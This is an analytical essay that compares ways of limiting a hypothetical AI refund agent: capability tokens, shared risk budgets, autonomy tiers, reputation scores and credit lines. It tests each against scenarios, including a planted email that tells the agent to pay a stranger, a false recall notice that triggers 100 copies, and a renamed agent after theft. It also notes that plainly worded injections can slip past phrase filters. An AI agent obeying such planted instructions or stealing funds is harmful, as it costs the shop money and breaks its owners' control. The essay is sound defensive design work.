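Suppose an online shop buys an AI agent from an outside vendor to handle refunds of up to $500. The agent reads customers' emails, decides who is owed money and pays about 50 refunds a day, averaging $100 each. The shop, its figures and its rules are all invented. It could limit the agent in five ways:

- Capabilities: the agent needs a signed token for each refund. The token allows one payment of up to $500, and only to the card that paid for the order.
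- Risk budget: all the shop's agents together may run up charges of $5,000 a day. The charge for a refund is 52% of its value, the share that Mohammadi and Bindschaedler used for simulated supplier orders.
- Autonomy tiers: the shop follows the AWS design, in which a new agent can only read. All copies of the agent share one score.
- Public reputation: the shop accepts any agent that has at least one ERC-8004 rating and an average of 90 or more.
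- Credit line: the shop limits the total value of refunds that it hasn't yet checked. The vendor pays a nonrefundable $500 for the first $500 of credit, and each refund that proves correct adds its own value to the line.

Zhang and colleagues designed AgentValve for paying sellers. It would block almost every refund, because receiving a customer's payment gives the shop no link towards that customer. The credit line in this example therefore differs from AgentValve by limiting what the shop can lose to the vendor's agent.

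The last four rows of the table concern an agent that already has 500 clean refunds and good ratings. The planted instruction is an email telling the agent to send $500 to a stranger's bank account. The shared trigger is a false recall notice, which leads 100 copies of the agent to each refund a $500 order to the customer who placed it. In the last row, the shop has caught the agent stealing, and the vendor sells it to the shop again under a new name.

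| Situation | Capabilities | Risk budget | Autonomy tiers | Public reputation | Credit line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | allow | allow | refuse | refuse | allow up to $500 |
| After 500 clean refunds | allow | allow | allow | allow | allow up to $50,500 |
| Planted instruction | refuse | allow | allow unless a filter catches it | allow | allow |
| New underlying model | allow | allow | allow if it passes tests | allow | allow |
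| 100 copies, one false notice | allow all 100 | allow 19 | allow all 100 | allow all 100 | allow all 100 |
| New name after theft | allow | allow, from the same budget | refuse | refuse until it has a good rating | allow up to $500, for another $500 fee |

### Where the schemes disagree

Only capabilities reliably stop the payment to the stranger, because only they check the payee against the order. The $500 is within the budget, and the agent's excellent record and ratings give no reason to block the payment. The AWS design's filter for known injection phrases may miss an email that says "please send my refund to this new account".

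Capabilities do nothing about the false recall notice. Each of the 100 refunds is for a real order, goes to the right card and stays within $500, yet together they cost $50,000. The budget stops them early:

charge for one refund = 0.52 × $500 = $260

refunds allowed = $5,000 / $260 = 19.2, so 19

The 19 refunds come to $9,500. If the shop gets back 75% of that, the average in the supplier simulation, it loses $2,375. If customers keep everything, it loses $9,500, nearly twice its budget. Charging the full value of each refund against the budget would limit the loss to $5,000, but then an ordinary day's 50 refunds would use the whole budget, compared with $2,600 when 52% of their value is charged.

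The credit line would have allowed only one of these refunds on the agent's first day. After 500 clean refunds averaging $100, it has grown by $50,000, which is just enough to allow all 100 of them. A limit that grows with every success can become too large to stop the first serious failure.

On the first day, capabilities and the budget let the agent start work immediately because neither depends on its history. The credit line allows about five average refunds, then makes the agent wait until somebody has checked them. Tiers and reputation don't allow a new agent to issue any refunds, which is safe but leaves the shop to issue them itself.

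Renaming the agent affects only the limits tied to the agent, not those tied to the shop. A renamed agent gets no new budget, because the budget covers all of the shop's agents together. Under the tier scheme it returns to probation, but it might need only three promotions at 50 actions each, or about three days' work, to regain full access. On the cheapest blockchain that Xiong and colleagues studied, the good rating it needs would cost a fraction of a cent. The credit line is a better deterrent, because the vendor must pay $500 for the chance to steal $500.

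The row for a new model is the most worrying, because all five schemes let the agent continue. AWS at least tests the new version first, but an agent that passes keeps a tier it earned with a different model. The limits in the tokens and the budget remain valid whichever model is running. The right charge may change, though. *Insuring Every Action* found that different models needed different reserves for the same task under the same contract.

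### What 500 clean refunds justify

If an agent has made no mistakes in 500 independent refunds, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/500, or 0.6%. Without human approval, the shop could therefore lose up to $3 per $500 refund on average if it recovers nothing.

Suppose a reviewer costs $1 per refund and catches every mistake. By this cautious measure, approval is worth paying for only on refunds above about $167, because 0.6% of a smaller refund is less than $1. The shop would need 1,500 clean refunds before it could drop approval for $500 refunds. But if the reviewer catches only 13.6% of mistakes, the rate at which Anthropic's testers blocked dangerous commands, reviewing a $500 refund prevents an average loss of at most 41 cents. The shop would then do better to improve the review or lower the maximum refund than to keep paying for approvals.

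Most of the agent's record also comes from small refunds. If only 25 of the 500 were above $400, the upper bound on the error rate for refunds of that size is about 11%, and the average loss on a $500 refund could be as high as about $56. The shop therefore has good evidence for automating small refunds but very little for automating large ones.

The shop may not know that the 500 refunds were correct. A customer who is wrongly refused will complain, but one who gets money they weren't owed has little reason to mention it. If "clean" only means that nobody complained, the record mostly measures whether the agent is generous enough. If the shop audited a random 50 of the 500 refunds and found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 5.8%, or an expected loss of at most $29 on a $500 refund.

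### What each scheme needs to know

| Scheme | Needed in advance | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | the payee and maximum amount for each order | the shop, from its sales records |
| Risk budget | the loss the shop will accept, and how much of a wrong refund it usually recovers | managers and the finance team |
| Autonomy tiers | the promotion rules, and later which refunds were right | managers and auditors |
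| Public reputation | ratings, and which reviewers to believe | strangers, then the shop |
| Credit line | a starting limit, and later which refunds were right | the shop and its auditors |

Capabilities have an advantage for this job because the shop already has the information needed to issue them. Its sales system recorded the card and the amount before the agent read any email. The advantage would be smaller for an agent that negotiates with suppliers, because the shop has no record of the right price in advance.

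The budget requires a forecast, and a shop that has never had a false recall can only guess how much it would recover from one. Tiers and the credit line require ongoing audits, which cost money even when the agent is doing well. Public reputation requires the least from the shop, but its inputs are the easiest to fake. It might help the shop choose a vendor, but it gives no reason to approve a particular refund.

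### Proposals that combine schemes

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind (2026), proposes giving agents standing permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks that are easy to reverse. An agent could qualify through membership of an organisation, a safety certificate or a reputation above some threshold. For high-stakes tasks, it would get permission only when needed and only for as long as the task lasts, sometimes with a person's approval.

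This suits the refund agent well, but the paper doesn't define where low stakes end. The shop could use its $167 break-even point, giving the agent standing permission below it and requiring approval above it. The paper also calls for certain checks to be mandatory for financial transactions, however much time skipping them would save. The shop could sensibly combine the two rules by comparing the payee with the order for every refund, even a $5 one, and asking a person to approve only the large ones.

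Tomašev and colleagues would also cancel an agent's active tokens, and any it had passed on, if its reputation suddenly dropped. With a public score, a rival could stop all the shop's refunds by posting one extreme rating. The paper lists false reports of failure among the threats to reputation systems. The shop should therefore let only its own audits trigger the cancellation. The paper proposes a framework and reports no experiments, so it provides no evidence about how often cancelling tokens this way would help or how often it would happen by mistake.

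Shi and colleagues proposed the rule that divides trust by risk. Their survey calculates the two as:

trust = source × certainty × consistency × tool × returned data

risk = the highest of confidentiality, irreversibility and spread

Every score is between 0 and 1. The trust scores measure how reliable the agent's sources are, how certain the model is, how consistently it reaches the same conclusion, whether the tool is trustworthy and whether the tool's output is safe to read. None of them measures the agent's track record, so the rule would treat the first refund and the 501st the same way.

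In one of the survey's examples, a web advertisement contains a hidden instruction for a phone agent to transfer money. Trust is 0.027 and risk is 1, so the ratio of trust to risk is far below the threshold of 1.5. But trust can never exceed 1, so a transfer that the user had clearly requested would fail too. The survey's other example has the same problem, with a risk of 0.9 and a threshold of 1.2.

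The response to the hidden text is also weaker than the rule implies. The phone warns the user and asks whether to proceed, rather than blocking the transfer. Many users would probably approve it.

A deeper difficulty is that the agent's job is to act on emails from strangers, which the survey puts in its least trusted class of source. If the source score is 0.1 and everything else is perfect, trust is 0.1, and even with a threshold of 1 the agent could issue only refunds with a risk of 0.1 or less. The capability check is more precise. It examines only the source of the payee, so an email can start a refund without determining where the money goes.

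Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, compare six reasons for one agent to trust another: a credential from a third party, the agent's description of itself, cryptographic proof of what it did, a stake, reputation, and outside constraints on its actions, which include capabilities. Their comparison is conceptual, and they conclude that none of the six is enough alone. Reputation, for instance, can't prevent a first disaster, and a stake doesn't deter someone willing to lose it. A proof can show that the approved program ran, but not that the customer was owed a refund.

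Their solution sorts actions into four tiers, T0 to T3, by how much is at stake, whereas the AWS tiers sort agents by their records. A small, reversible refund would belong in T1, which requires a signed request, a narrow permission, a lasting receipt and a small refundable deposit. More consequential actions belong in T2, which requires proof or independent validation, and a stake or insurance that reflects the worst possible loss. T3 adds human control and limits that nobody can override.

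Sorting actions one at a time doesn't solve the problem of the false recall notice, because each of the 100 refunds could qualify for T1. Hu and Rong recommend rate limits and circuit breakers, but their blueprint has no shared limit on total losses, so the shop would need to add a risk budget.

### Should trust ever lift a hard limit?

In the AWS design, a "forbid" rule blocks an agent on probation from writing or deleting, and overrides any permissions the agent has. Promotion removes the rule. Tomašev and colleagues similarly place value caps and mandatory oversight on agents with little trust, and let those with a high reputation work with minimal intervention.

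The argument for this approach is that limits have drawbacks. Requiring a proven agent to get approval for every $20 refund wastes the reviewer's time and adds to approval fatigue. If good performance never changes anything, the shop also doesn't benefit from its audits.

Hu and Rong, by contrast, would use reputation to rank agents, adjust rate limits and decide how often to check, but not "to waive core safety guarantees". Similarly, a low trust score in AgentCap can deprive an agent of tokens, but even a perfect score doesn't permit actions outside the policy. Under Agent Control Plane's *agent graduation ladder*, a configuration for promoting agents, an agent with at least 92% accuracy and 50 completed actions no longer needs human approval, but its actions must still pass the safety policy.

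The two sides differ less than they seem to, because Hu and Rong also let reputation lift the probationary caps on small payments. A track record is relevant to a limit when it contains evidence about the failure that the limit is meant to prevent. The approval requirement mainly guards against ordinary mistakes, and 500 audited refunds are good evidence about those. The payee check guards against planted instructions, and if none of the 500 emails contained one, the record gives no evidence of how the agent would respond.

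The same applies to the daily budget, which guards against events that affect every copy at once. At 50 refunds a day, 500 clean refunds cover only ten days. Ten days without a shared failure put an upper bound of 26% on the daily chance of one. Reducing that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 days, more than eight years, and the shop would have replaced the model many times by then. An excellent record therefore can't justify raising the budget from $5,000 to $50,000.

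The strongest objection to a fixed limit is that it will sometimes block payments the shop should make. If the recall were genuine, the budget would delay 81 of the 100 refunds. But a person can check the recall with the manufacturer and approve them as an exception. That decision depends on new information about the recall, not on the agent's trust score. A trust score should be able to remove the approval step for small refunds, but should never remove the payee check or raise the daily total.

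### The order of the checks

If a payment must pass every check, the order doesn't affect whether a single refund goes through. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao make this point about AgentCap's seven tests. But the order still matters in practice because some checks use up something, such as a reviewer's time or part of the budget. For the refund agent, a sensible sequence would be:

1. Confirm that the agent isn't suspended and that its model and prompt match the version that earned its record. Treat a changed version as new.
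2. Refuse anything outside the fixed limits, including a payee that doesn't match the order.
3. Check whether the budget could cover the refund, without reserving anything yet.
4. Use the track record and the amount to decide whether a person must approve the refund, and get that approval if necessary.
5. Reserve the charge, confirm that nobody has cancelled the agent's permission in the meantime, and pay.
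6. Audit a random sample of refunds and add the results to the track record.

The fixed limits come before human approval so that nobody can approve a payment to a stranger by mistake. The second step would stop the email with the planted instruction. That refusal should alert the shop but shouldn't automatically demote the agent, because automatic demotion would let attackers block refunds, as they could with AgentCap's trust score.

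The system checks the budget before approval and reserves the money afterward because approval can take hours. If it reserved money before a person reviewed the request, an attacker could use up the day's budget with refund requests that nobody would approve. If it checked the budget only before approval, two reviewers could each approve a refund when the budget had room for only one. Because the system reserves the money after approval, the second refund has to wait.

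The false recall notice would pass the first two steps because the agents and orders are genuine. Each refund is above $167, so a person would review it. A reviewer who noticed several identical $500 requests might check the recall before approving more. If the reviewer approved them all, the budget would still block the twentieth refund.
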